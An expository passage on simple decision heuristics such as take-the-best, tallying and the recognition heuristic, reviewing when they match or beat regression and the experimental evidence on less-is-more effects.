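Brighton had already tested take-the-best on the German cities against methods other than plain regression, which critics could call an easy opponent. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer report similar results for three more environments: house prices, the number of species on Galápagos islands, and the lifespans of mammals. Take-the-best beat nearest neighbour, C4.5 and CART (another program that builds decision trees) at most or all sample sizes. Brighton and Gigerenzer add that it is statistically obvious that the rule must lose in some environments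 and against some competitors.

### Three structures in which one cue is enough

In these contests, a rule using one cue often does as well as a weighted sum, partly because the two methods must choose the same option in many pairs. A linear rule picks the option with the higher weighted sum, so only the sign of the difference between the sums matters. Three structures determine that sign, even for someone who knows little about the weights.

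The simplest case is dominance, where option A is at least as good as option B on every cue and better on at least one. If one house is larger and newer than another and has as many bathrooms, any formula in which size, newness and bathrooms all count in favour gives it the higher score. Tallying and take-the-best, with its cues in any order, also pick that house, so a person needs to know only whether each cue counts for or against an option.

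Cumulative dominance requires her to know the order of the weights as well, though not their size. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013), gives the example of two piles of American coins:

| Pile | One dollar | Fifty cents | Ten cents | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 | $8.20 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1 | $5.60 |

Pile A does not dominate pile B, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But if she counts down from the most valuable coins, A has 6 worth a dollar or more to B's 3, 10 worth fifty cents or more to B's 8, and 12 in all to B's 9. A is ahead at every step, so she can match each coin in B with a different coin in A that is worth at least as much. A must therefore be worth more, and this would hold for any values that keep the coins in the same order.

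The same reasoning in symbols uses the differences between the piles, which are 3, −1 and 1 coins. For weights w₁ > w₂ > w₃ > 0, the difference in value can be rewritten as

3w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 3(w₁ − w₂) + 2(w₂ − w₃) + 3w₃

where 3, 2 and 3 are the running totals of the differences. Each term on the right is positive, so the sum is too. With the actual values it comes to 1.50 + 0.80 + 0.30 = $2.60. Take-the-best decides by the dollar coins and picks A, and someone who just counts coins also picks A. In general, a person who counts may find a tie where the linear rule does not, but she never picks the opposite option.

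The third structure is noncompensatory weights, where each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights below it, so the lower cues together cannot outweigh a higher one. For example, suppose four yes-or-no cues have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and that A has only the feature with the highest weight while B has the other three. The linear rule gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.875, so it picks A, as does take-the-best. Tallying picks B by three to one. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that with yes-or-no cues and noncompensatory weights, take-the-best and the linear rule agree on every pair, provided they use the same cue order and directions.

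The proof works only for yes-or-no cues. If A is ahead by 0.1 on the first cue and B is ahead by 0.9 on the second, the linear rule with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A 0.1 and B 0.45 and picks B, while take-the-best decides by the first cue and picks A.

In 2006, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Martignon proved a stronger result. Take-the-best is optimal, not just equal to the linear rule, if the cues are independent of each other given which option is larger and the odds of each cue exceed the product of the odds of all the cues below it. The odds of a cue with validity v are v / (1 − v). Cues with validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65 have odds of 9, 2.33 and 1.86. The lower two multiply to 4.33, so if both contradict the best cue, the odds are still 9 to 4.33, or about two to one, that the best cue is right.

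The German cities fail this test. The exposition cue, with a validity of 0.91, has odds of about 10, but the next two cues, football and Intercity, have odds of 6.7 and 3.5, whose product is about 24. Take-the-best still did well on the cities, so it can succeed without the structure that guarantees its success.

### How common the structures are

Şimşek measured all three in 51 data sets on subjects from ecology to sports, with between 12 and 601 objects and between 3 and 21 cues. The linear rule was a regression with a penalty on large weights, which made it a stronger benchmark than the linear rule used in 1999. Şimşek counted how often one object dominated the other or the two were equivalent, in which case a linear rule also has to guess.

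| Average over 51 data sets | Exact cue values | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with dominance or equivalence | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance or equivalence | 58% | 87% |
| Pairs in which the first cue that tells the objects apart gives the linear rule's answer | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy of the linear rule | 79% | 74% |

Truly noncompensatory weights were much rarer. With yes-or-no cues, only 17% of the fitted linear rules had them, and in 32 of the 51 data sets almost none did. Yet the first cue that distinguished two objects almost always gave the same answer as the full weighted sum.

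The two findings are compatible because lower cues outweigh a higher one only when enough of them contradict it at once. Suppose three independent yes-or-no cues have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and each cue is "yes" for half of the objects. These weights are compensatory, since 0.8 + 0.6 is more than 1. But the best cue distinguishes the objects in only half of the pairs, and the other two cues both contradict it in one sixteenth of those. Take-the-best and the linear rule therefore disagree on about 3% of all pairs, and on even fewer if the cues are positively correlated.

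Şimşek also compared the linear rule with a rule that checks the cues in order of their linear weights and decides by the first one that differs between the options. In the median data set, this one-cue rule was 96% as accurate as the linear rule with exact values and almost 100% as accurate with yes-or-no cues. It was only 51% as accurate in the worst data set and 11% more accurate in the best.

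The one-cue rule agrees with the linear rule partly because reducing cues to yes or no discards detail, which lowered the linear rule's accuracy by five points. The one-cue rule also took the direction and order of its cues from the linear rule, which was fitted to nearly all the other objects. Şimşek's study therefore shows that a simple rule with the right cue order loses little accuracy, but it leaves open how a person with few cases would find that order.

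### Learning from a handful of cases

*Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) took up this question with 63 data sets. Şimşek and Buckmann first applied the same calculation as for weak city cues learned from five pairs, but to a single pair. If the cue's validity is 0.7, a person who has seen one pair has an accuracy of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on the next. That is 83% of the 0.70 she would reach if she knew the cue's direction for certain, and they show that this share is never lower for any cue validity. They conclude that a person can make great progress from very few cases.

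That percentage overstates what she has learned, though, because a coin toss is right half of the time, which is already 71% of 0.70. From one pair, she has gained 8 of the 20 percentage points that the cue can add to chance. Şimşek and Buckmann's better point is that learning is quickest where it is most useful, both for ranking cues and for learning their directions. After three pairs, a person who knows the directions of two cues and uses the one that has done better is at least 91% as accurate as the truly better cue.

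They then trained several methods on a growing number of independent pairs from each data set. Tallying was generally the most accurate when there were very few pairs. Its advantage faded as the pairs accumulated, and when the methods could learn from half of the objects, tallying came last:

| Method, trained on half of the objects | Correct on new pairs, average of 63 data sets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
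| CART (decision tree) | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Take-the-best, cues ranked by conditional validity | 74.3% |
| Single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Logistic regression, which estimates weights for the probability that one object is larger, beat take-the-best by less than half a point. The single-cue rule is even simpler than take-the-best. It uses only the cue that worked best in training, guesses if that cue does not tell the objects apart, and trailed take-the-best by less than one point. This suggests that with exact values, where two objects are rarely equal on any cue, take-the-best is in practice close to a single-cue rule.

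Katsikopoulos and colleagues had reached a slightly different ranking using training sets of two to ten objects. Tallying was best with two objects, and take-the-best with exact cue values was best with three or more, leading the runner-up by at least five points with five to ten objects. Şimşek and Buckmann point out that this earlier comparison did not include tallying with exact values. The numbers of training cases in the two studies are also not directly comparable, because Katsikopoulos and colleagues counted objects while Şimşek and Buckmann counted pairs, and seven objects form 21 pairs.

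Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that regression on yes-or-no cues never beat minimalist, the rule that tries cues in random order, with samples of up to ten objects. Regression on exact values overtook minimalist at six objects and tallying at nine.

Naive Bayes did even worse with two objects, scoring 50%, the same as guessing. A cue that has pointed the right way once and never the wrong way gets an estimated validity of 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. Naive Bayes multiplies such numbers together, so when cues with an estimated validity of 1 point to different objects, both products are zero. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record changes the estimate to (1 + 1) / (1 + 0 + 2) = 0.67, and this raised accuracy from 50% to 58%. The imaginary cases are a mild prior, and the method still used all the information.

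### When a fitting structure is not enough

Take-the-best does not always do better where the weights are noncompensatory. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a greedy version, which ranks cues by conditional validity, in two invented environments. Take-the-best lost in the noncompensatory environment and won in the other.

The noncompensatory environment contains one object for each combination of yes and no cue values. With three cues, it has eight objects. An object's criterion value is the sum of 4 if the first cue is yes, 2 if the second is yes and 1 if the third is yes, so the values run from 0 to 7. Take-the-best has no bias in this environment because it gets every pair right once it has the cues in the right order.

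Take-the-best still lost because its cue order is harder to learn. It ranks the cues by their validity over all pairs, and in this environment the validities are 1, 0.75 and 0.625. With six cues, the last two would be about 0.53 and 0.52. A person with a small sample can hardly tell such cues apart, so she often ranks them wrongly. The greedy version sets aside the pairs that the first cue has decided. On the remaining pairs, the second cue is right every time and the third only 75% of the time. This gap is wider than the one between 0.75 and 0.625, so a person using the greedy version finds the right order sooner.

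The other environment contained highly redundant cues. Each was always right when it told two objects apart, and they differed only in their cutoffs, like questions asking whether a person is taller than 1.60, 1.70 or 1.80 metres. Any order of such cues is correct, so a person only has to learn their directions, which she can do from all the pairs she has seen. If she uses the greedy version, she sets aside the pairs that each cue tells apart and soon has none left. Suppose she has seen people of 1.55, 1.65 and 1.85 metres and ranks the 1.80 question first. The only pair left is the two shorter people, who both answer no to the 1.70 question, so she learns nothing about it unless she goes back to the pairs she set aside.

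A proof that a rule fits the structure of an environment applies to a person who already knows the right cue order. If she has to learn the order, how fast she can learn it matters as much as the fit, and in this case a noncompensatory structure made learning harder.

Real data sets look more like the redundant environment. In 35 of Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 data sets, take-the-best was more accurate than the greedy version for some training sizes and never less accurate. The reverse held in 4. In 2, the learning curves crossed and the greedy version ended ahead, and in the remaining 22 there was no difference. In experiments and simulations from 2007, Anja Dieckmann and Jörg Rieskamp also found that redundancy favours take-the-best. When cues were highly correlated, it matched or beat a more cautious rule under which a person keeps looking until two cues favour the same option.

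### The objection from moderate priors

In the strongest statistical objection, Parpart and colleagues accept all these results but argue that heuristics do well because they amount to strong prior beliefs that happen to suit many environments. They say that ignoring information has no advantage of its own.

Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

(squared errors on the known cases) + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

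With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and depend less on random variation in the sample. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a normal prior on each weight, centred on zero with width η. A smaller η means a stronger prior and a larger θ.

Suppose the person also knows the direction of each cue, so she cuts the prior off at zero and keeps only the side with the right sign. As she makes the prior stronger, the weights shrink and become more alike. In the limit, the expected value of each is about 0.8η, whatever the data. A choice between two options depends only on the relative size of the weights, and these are now equal, so she makes the same choices as someone who uses tallying.

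Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best from a different prior, which suppresses information about how the cues overlap but keeps information about how each cue relates to the criterion. When this prior is infinitely strong, the weights become equivalent to cue validities, and deciding by the largest weight among the cues that distinguish the options is the same as using take-the-best. With no prior, the model is ordinary regression. Each heuristic therefore sits at one end of a scale with regression at the other, and the researchers could test the models in between.

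They did so on the same twenty data sets that Czerlinski and colleagues had used. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all twenty, for both heuristics. For tallying, they report that this held at every training sample size. In the tallying comparison, where every method was given the cue directions, even ordinary regression beat tallying. When the methods had to learn the directions, the heuristics were again more accurate than ordinary regression. Much of tallying's advantage over regression thus seems to come from regression giving some cues weights with the wrong sign.

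A mixture of two methods shows why the middle of the scale tends to win. Take again the method that always answers 7 when the truth is 10 and the one that answers 6 or 14, with squared errors of 9 and 16. Someone who mixes them, giving a share s to the method that uses data, has a bias of 3(1 − s) and a variance of 16s², so that

squared error = 9(1 − s)² + 16s²

The error is smallest at s = 0.36, where it is 5.76, compared with 9 for the heuristic, which ignores the data, and 16 for the method that trusts the data fully. Any s between 0 and 0.72 gives a smaller error than the heuristic, so using the data cautiously beats both methods.

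### What the heuristics camp can answer

Gigerenzer and Brighton already knew that restraint helps. In 2009 they listed ridge regression, which accepts bias to reduce variance, among the findings in favour of their view. The disagreement is over whether a person should go as far as ignoring information, and that depends on how she would find the right strength for her prior. In the example above, she can calculate s = 0.36 only if she knows the bias and the variance, which requires knowing the truth.

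Brighton and Gigerenzer made this point some years before Parpart and colleagues published. They write that when the process that generates the data is unknown, a person can still optimise, but she must knowingly optimise the wrong criterion. Parpart and colleagues' own guarantee, that a Bayesian model never loses by using more data, likewise assumes that the model is correctly specified, which is the same kind of condition as Savage's small world. Parpart and colleagues' simulations show that a good prior strength existed for every data set, but not that a person with few cases would have picked it.

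In Şimşek's 51 data sets, the program chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on the training cases. This raised the accuracy of regression by an average of 1.2% with exact values and 0.5% with yes-or-no cues, and by as much as 19% in some data sets. So a computer can find a useful strength from training cases alone, at least when they include nearly all the objects. These results don't show whether a person could do so from seven cases.

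Fu and Sridharan (2026), two computer scientists who build on Gigerenzer's programme, object more directly in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*. They write that Parpart and colleagues examined only a few basic heuristics in simple problems, under strong assumptions about what the decision-maker knows, and that treating heuristics as priors gives no insight into how people reach a decision. The last point is fair, and Parpart and colleagues themselves leave open whether the brain uses heuristics because the intermediate models are too hard to compute, or runs something like an intermediate model that a heuristic merely resembles. The complaint about simple problems is less convincing, because Gigerenzer's group had chosen those problems to show the strength of its rules.

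Simple rules and regression can also be combined. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022) describes a method that first fits tallying or take-the-best to the training data, then fits a regression with a penalty that pulls the weights towards the heuristic's weights instead of towards zero. The stronger the penalty, the closer the result is to the heuristic and the less the data can correct it.

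### When complex models predict better

Gigerenzer has since co-written *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli et al., 2025), a *PNAS* review that treats simplicity as one tool among several. It examines when simple scientific models serve researchers better than complex ones, and it separates two meanings of "simple" that people debating heuristics tend to confuse. A model can be simple because it has few components, such as causes or variables, or because it is inflexible, meaning that it is compatible with few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics is inflexible despite its many theoretical components, because it makes extremely precise predictions.

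Take-the-best is frugal because a person looks up only a few cues for each decision, but it is more flexible than it looks. Nine cues can be put in 9! orders, with two possible directions for each cue, which makes about 186 million possible versions of the rule. The greedy version chooses from the same set, so inflexibility cannot explain why take-the-best outperforms it on real data.

Dubova and colleagues conclude that simplifying improves predictions when the assumptions behind it are reliable and worsens them when they are wrong. Assuming that an untested drug does nothing for a given illness will usually predict well, since most drugs do nothing for it, but assuming that aspirin has no side effects will predict badly. They see little evidence that complex models are better at predicting which offenders will commit new crimes or how disadvantaged families will fare. However, they note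 that very complex models have been more successful for protein structures and climate, and that simple models of brain activity have led researchers to infer oscillations that were not there.

They also discuss the finding that models with more adjustable numbers than data points can predict new cases well, which the London example would not lead anyone to expect. A curve with 30 coefficients can pass through 30 temperatures in only one way, and it swings wildly between them. With 1,000 coefficients, countless curves pass through the same points, and a fitting procedure that selects a smooth one may predict accurately. Variance therefore does not have to keep growing as a model gets larger. This removes a general argument for small models, but not the evidence from the contests, which compared the simple rules with particular methods on small samples.

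Tallying's accuracy depends heavily on whether the simplifying assumption is right, as a survey of Berlin students by Katsikopoulos and colleagues shows. They tested tallying with the cue directions that most of the students had chosen and with directions learned from half of the objects. In the seven data sets where common sense was a good guide, tallying got 68% of the pairs right with the students' directions, two points more than with learned ones. In the three where common sense misled the students, it got 41%, against 69% with learned directions.

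Katsikopoulos and colleagues explain the split with the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Adding voters makes the majority more reliable if each voter is right more often than not, and less reliable if each is wrong more often than not. The same holds when a person counts cues. If she counts five independent cues that each point the right way 60% of the time, she is right on 68% of the pairs. If she has all five directions backwards, she is right on only 32%, compared with 40% if she had used just one of them.

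## Choosing by name recognition alone

People who count cues or check them in order need to know some facts about the options. Sometimes a person knows only that she has heard of one option and not the other. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) studied a rule for this situation, the recognition heuristic, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*. Someone who uses it infers that the option she has heard of has the higher value on the criterion, and she looks for nothing else. Take-the-best begins with the same step but can go on to other cues. The recognition heuristic depends only on whether she has come across the name before, not on how much she knows about the option or how easily it comes to mind, so it differs from Kahneman and Tversky's availability.

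### San Diego or San Antonio?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, although they knew less about the cities. They had all heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

This illustrates the idea better than it supports it. If six of the dozen were German and each had the Americans' two-in-three chance of being right, all six would be right by luck about 9% of the time. The Germans who knew both names couldn't have used the rule to get the answer. San Antonio had also overtaken San Diego by the 2010 census, so a German who knows only San Diego would now choose wrongly.

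In 2009 a BBC radio programme asked listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee is larger. *The recognition heuristic* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2011), a review of the first decade of research, reports that 65% in New York and 82% in London correctly said Detroit. Goldstein had already seen German students beat American ones on this pair, so the result doesn't show how often ignorance helps in general.

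Gigerenzer's group had found the effect by accident. Ulrich Hoffrage needed one easy and one hard set of questions for his dissertation, and gave German students pairs of German cities and pairs of American cities. The students scored slightly higher on the American ones. The group puzzled over this for days until a colleague, Anton Kühberger, pointed out that the students had heard of nearly all the German cities, so they could use an unfamiliar name as a clue only on the American questions.

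Peter Ayton and Dilek Önkal ran a more demanding test, in which 50 Turkish and 54 British students predicted the results of all 32 matches in one round of the English FA Cup. The Turkish students knew very little about English football but got 63% right, against 66% for the British. When the Turkish students found one team familiar and the other completely unfamiliar, they chose the familiar one in 627 of 662 cases.

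### How accurate the rule should be

How well a person can do with the recognition heuristic depends on how many names she knows. Suppose there are N objects, of which she recognises n, and that a test consists of all possible pairs. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, of three kinds:

- In n(N − n) pairs she recognises one object. She uses the recognition heuristic and is right with probability a.
- In (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs she recognises neither object. She guesses and is right half of the time.
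- In n(n − 1)/2 pairs she recognises both. She falls back on whatever else she knows, such as which city has a football team, and is right with probability b.

The number a, called the recognition validity, is cue validity with recognition as the cue. It differs from person to person because it depends on which names each person knows. The number b is the validity of her further knowledge.

Dividing each count by the total number of pairs, multiplying by the chance of a right answer and adding up gives her expected share of correct answers:

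f(n) = 2 · (n/N) · ((N − n)/(N − 1)) · a + ((N − n)/N) · ((N − n − 1)/(N − 1)) · ½ + (n/N) · ((n − 1)/(N − 1)) · b

Goldstein and Gigerenzer apply this to three sisters in Paris who face a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has never heard of any of the cities, the middle one has overheard half of the names at her parents' parties, and the eldest has studied and knows all 100. For the two older sisters, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6. The table gives the sisters' scores and those of people who recognize intermediate numbers of cities.

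| Cities recognised | Pairs with one recognised | Pairs with neither | Pairs with both | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (youngest sister) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 80.9% | 0.9% | 55.5% |
| 20 | 32.3% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 60.1% |
| 50 (middle sister) | 50.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 67.6% |
| 60 | 48.5% | 15.8% | 35.8% | 68.1% |
| 90 | 18.2% | 0.9% | 80.9% | 63.5% |
| 100 (eldest sister) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60.0% |

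The middle sister beats the eldest by almost eight points. When a person learns a new city's name, she can use recognition instead of guessing if that city is paired with one she doesn't know, so her chance of being right rises from 50% to 80%. If it is paired with a city she already knew, she can no longer use recognition, and her chance falls from 80% to 60%. The gains are larger until she knows about 60 names, after which the losses are larger.

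When there are many objects, the best share of them to recognise is

(2a − 1) / (4a − 2b − 1)

which here is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. If b is as high as a, the expression equals 1, and a person does best by recognising everything. So knowing every name can be worse than knowing half of them, but only if recognition is a better guide than her further knowledge, that is, if a is larger than b.

At the other end of the table, someone who has heard of only ten cities gets 56% right, little better than chance. Her recognition is as reliable as the middle sister's, but in four pairs out of five she recognises neither city and has to guess. The American students whom Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested over the years knew about a fifth of the 100 largest German cities. With the same a and b they would score 60%, the same as someone who had heard of all of them, so a person would have to recognise more than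 about a fifth of the cities before her ignorance gave her an advantage.

### Why a name carries information, and when it misleads

People hear of large cities more often because newspapers write about them more often. To check this, Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which ones they had heard of. The number of articles about a city correlated 0.70 with its population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who had heard of it. Population and recognition correlated 0.60. For American cities in the German weekly *Die Zeit*, the corresponding correlations were 0.72, 0.86 and 0.66.

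Recognition therefore correlates more closely with news coverage than with the quantity being judged. Essen and Dortmund are large, but the newspaper rarely mentioned them and few people in Chicago knew them. When coverage correlates with that quantity, recognition can be a very good guide. Among 20 residents of Berlin, the average recognition validity was 0.95 for the populations of the ten largest Indian cities, 0.85 for the heights of the ten highest mountains and 0.64 for the sizes of the ten largest seas.

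The rule fails when people know names for reasons unrelated to the criterion. Rüdiger Pohl found that recognising a Swiss city had a validity of 0.86 for its population but only 0.51 for its distance from the centre of Switzerland. When the recognition validity, a, is 0.5, using recognition is no better than guessing, and when a is lower, it is worse. If a were 0.4 for the middle sister, she would get 47% of the pairs right, compared with the 50% she could expect from tossing a coin for all of them.

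Pohl's participants sensibly chose the city they recognised in 89% of the population questions but only 54% of the distance questions. In another of his experiments, participants chose the mountain they recognised 89% of the time, even though recognition happened to have a validity of only 0.49 for those mountains. Famous mountains are usually higher, and the task gave participants no sign that this set was an exception.

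Advertisers can produce this kind of failure on purpose, since buying publicity may be cheaper than improving a product. In a 1990 study by Wayne Hoyer and Steven Brown, most people in a blind tasting preferred a high-quality peanut butter to two low-quality ones. When the researchers put a familiar brand name on a low-quality jar, 73% of the tasters chose it. When they put an unfamiliar name on the high-quality jar, only 20% chose it.

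Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed that repetition alone can do some of the same damage. They tested 16 Munich residents on the populations of American cities once a week for four weeks, without telling them anything about the cities. By the fourth week, some names that had been new to them in the first had become familiar. On questions where they had originally recognised only one of the two cities, the share of times they chose the other city rose from 9.6% to 17.2%, and their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. Both the drop in accuracy and the group were small, but the drop was in the expected direction.

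### Tennis players and company shares

The psychologists Sascha Serwe and Christian Frings expected the rule to fail in tennis, where players rise and fall quickly and people know their own country's players best. They asked German amateur players and people who didn't play tennis which contestants in the 2003 Wimbledon men's singles they had heard of. Then they ranked the contestants by how many people recognized them and predicted that the better-known player would win each match.

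| Basis of prediction | Matches predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Recognition by amateur players | 72% |
| Seeding by the Wimbledon experts | 69% |
| ATP Champions Race | 68% |
| ATP Entry Ranking | 66% |
| Recognition by people who don't play tennis | 66% |

The two ATP lists are official rankings based on players' results over the past year. Benjamin Scheibehenne and Arndt Bröder found a similar result for Wimbledon in 2005, so the 2003 result was probably not a fluke. But the amateurs' recognition correctly predicted only about four more of the 127 matches than the expert seeding did, so it is safer to conclude that recognition did as well as the experts' lists.

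These predictions also pool the recognition of a whole group rather than relying on one person's. Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, report that the amateurs had heard of 48% of the contestants on average, with a recognition validity of 0.73, and the non-players of only 9%, with a validity of 0.67. If matches were random pairs, an amateur who used recognition where she could and guessed otherwise would be right about 62% of the time, and a non-player about 53%. The non-players reached 66% as a group because different people knew different names.

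The evidence from the stock market is much weaker. In December 1996, Bernhard Borges and colleagues built portfolios of the shares recognised by at least 90% of a group of laypeople or experts in Germany or the United States. After six months, the German shares that German laypeople recognised had gained 47%, against 34% for the German index and 13% for the least recognised shares. Six of the eight portfolios beat the index, a mutual fund and randomly drawn portfolios. But all eight covered the same six months and drew on only two markets, so they are far fewer than eight independent tests. Patric Andersson and Tim Rakow could not consistently reproduce the result in 2007. Mousavi and Gigerenzer concede that recognised shares may beat the index only when the market is rising.

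### Do people rely on recognition alone?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 22 Chicago students all the pairs from the 25 or 30 largest German cities and asked which city in each pair had more inhabitants. When students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average. The lowest rate for any student was 73%.

In *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, Daniel Oppenheimer (2003) objected that someone who picks Berlin over a city she has never heard of may do so because she knows that Berlin is huge, not because she recognizes its name. To separate the two explanations, he paired real places with invented ones such as Heingjing and Schretzburg. In one experiment, the real places were towns near Stanford University whose size the participants roughly knew. Participants judged the real town to be larger in only 37% of the trials. In another, the places were famous for reasons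 unrelated to size, such as Chernobyl for its nuclear disaster, Nantucket for a limerick and Timbuktu for a figure of speech. People judged the real place to be larger in just over 40% of the trials. In both experiments, people usually chose the name they couldn't have heard before, the opposite of what the recognition heuristic predicts.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply in their 2011 review that these experiments fall outside the rule's domain. They argue that a person who knows a town is small does not need to infer its size from its name, and that because the invented cities belong to no real set of cities, nobody could say how well recognition predicts size among them. This is a reasonable account of when to use the rule, but it narrows the original claim. In 2002 they had written that the rule predicts that people will choose a recognised object even when they recognise it because its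 value is small. Oppenheimer had anticipated the reply. He argued that if a person has to think about what she knows of Chernobyl before deciding whether recognition is a good guide, she is no longer deciding on one cue.

The defenders now say that a person first notices that she recognises only one of the objects, then judges whether to rely on recognition in that case. Kirsten Volz and colleagues found some support for this with brain imaging. A brain area linked to evaluative judgements was active when people judged which of two cities was larger, but not when they only said whether they had heard of a city. Gigerenzer and Goldstein admit that researchers don't yet understand how the evaluation works, so the theory can't predict when a person will set the rule aside.

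Goldstein and Gigerenzer tried to test whether people ignore evidence that contradicts name recognition. They taught 21 students that 9 of the 30 largest German cities have a team in the top football division, that cities with a team are larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs, and which of eight well-known cities have a team. They then asked the students which was larger, a recognised city that they knew had no team or a city they had never heard of. The students chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases (92%).

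The contrary evidence was feeble, though. The students knew of four cities with a team and four without, so 5 of the remaining 22 had one. From football alone, the chance that the unknown city was larger is

(5/22) × 0.78 + (17/22) × 0.5 ≈ 0.56

A student who considered the football teams, and also believed that recognised cities are larger 80% of the time, would still choose the recognised city. The experiment therefore can't distinguish students who ignored the teams from students who gave them their proper weight.

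Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth used a stronger cue: whether an American city has an international airport. German participants chose the recognised city 98% of the time when they had learned that it has such an airport, 95% when they had learned nothing about an airport, and 82% when they had learned that it has none. Richter and Späth concluded that people combine recognition with other knowledge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein obtained the individual data and found that, even when the city had no airport, most participants chose it in 97% to 100% of their 32 judgements. The lower average came from a minority who seemed to guess or to follow some other rule. In experiments by Thorsten Pachur, Bröder and Julian Marewski, about half of the participants chose the recognised city every time, although they knew three facts that counted against it.

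Benjamin Hilbig and Pohl reasoned that people who go by recognition alone should choose the recognised city equally often whether or not it is the larger one, since they have no way of telling. In their 2008 experiment, participants chose it in 82% of the pairs where it was larger and 76% of those where it was smaller, so some of them must have known something more.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people use recognition alone in a share r of cases, and otherwise choose by other knowledge that is right with probability b. Then they pick the recognised city with probability r + (1 − r)b when it is the larger one, and r + (1 − r)(1 − b) when it is the smaller one. The two add up to 1 + r, which gives

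r = 0.82 + 0.76 − 1 = 0.58

About four in five choices agreed with the recognition heuristic, but on these assumptions people used it in fewer than three in five. In 2010 Hilbig, Edgar Erdfelder and Pohl published a full measurement model for estimating this rate. We can't tell from an average like 0.58 whether everyone uses the rule some of the time or some people always use it, but the individual data from the airport study suggest that the second is at least part of the explanation.

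The defenders' best argument is that critics who say people weigh recognition against other cues have rarely specified how. Marewski and colleagues did so in 2010, formulating five models that combine recognition with other knowledge and comparing how well each predicted people's judgements about elections and city sizes. None did better than the recognition heuristic, even though the five had adjustable parameters and the heuristic has none. This supports the heuristic as a predictor of people's choices, but it is weaker evidence about how they make them, because a simple model can predict best for the same statistical reasons that take-the-best can beat regression.

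Pachur, Peter Todd, Gigerenzer and others found evidence that people do not apply the rule blindly. Across 11 studies, the share of judgements that agreed with the rule had a correlation of 0.64 with recognition validity. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.57 across 43 experimental conditions. In one study, young adults followed recognition in 95% of judgements about American cities, where its validity was 0.90, but in only 64% of judgements about how common infectious diseases are, where it was 0.62. Within a single task, however, people whose own recognition was more valid did not rely on it more, so people seem to sense which kinds of question suit the rule but not how well it works for them personally.

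### Is less more for real people?

The three sisters are imaginary, and the formula assumes that a and b stay the same however many names a person knows. Goldstein and Gigerenzer ran a simulation without this assumption. Their program learned the names of the 83 German cities in order of their fame among Chicago students, starting with Munich, and after each new name it answered questions on all pairs. Accuracy rose and then fell. When the program also learned all nine cues from the 1996 contest, accuracy still fell slightly at the end.

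Real people show the effect less clearly. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 Chicago students on the 22 largest cities of the United States and of Germany. The students got 71.1% right on American cities and 71.4% on German ones, although they knew much more about American cities and had heard of only about half of the German ones. In a similar test by Pohl, German participants showed the opposite of a less-is-more effect. They did better on German cities than on Italian or Belgian ones, even though recognition was more valid for the foreign cities than their further knowledge was for the German ones.

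The results are mixed partly because the effect should usually be small. Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, calculates that with a recognition validity of 0.8 and a knowledge validity of 0.7, a person who recognises the ideal number of options beats one who recognises them all by only 2.6 percentage points. Few experiments have enough participants to detect a difference that small.

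Pachur also found that the formula's assumption is often false. In nine of ten data sets, on topics from hockey players to pop musicians, people who had heard of more objects were also better at choosing between two objects they knew. This is as one would expect, since someone who has heard of more cities has usually also learned more about them. The added knowledge can easily cancel the effect. If the middle sister's further knowledge improves from 0.6 to 0.7 by the time she has heard of all 100 cities, she gets 70% correct, up from 67.6% at the start.

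In all ten data sets, recognition was more valid than further knowledge, so the formula predicts a less-is-more effect in every one. Pachur saw signs of the effect in only some of them. When he put the observed correlations into a simulation, the predicted effect shrank in all ten, by 4% to 92%. It almost disappeared for predicting which of two hockey players had scored more career points.

Michael Lee tested the effect directly with new data in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect* (2015). Lee had 225 students at the University of California, Irvine, judge pairs of cities from Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, and mark the cities they recognised. When they recognised only one city, they were ten times as likely to choose it as the other. Those choices were right 74% of the time, compared with 64% when they recognised both cities.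 Almost every student showed this pattern.

So the condition for a less-is-more effect was met, with a well above b. Yet when Lee compared students who recognised few, some or most of the cities, accuracy rose slowly with the number recognised instead of peaking in the middle group. The data favoured a straight upward line over a peaked curve by a factor of at least 15.

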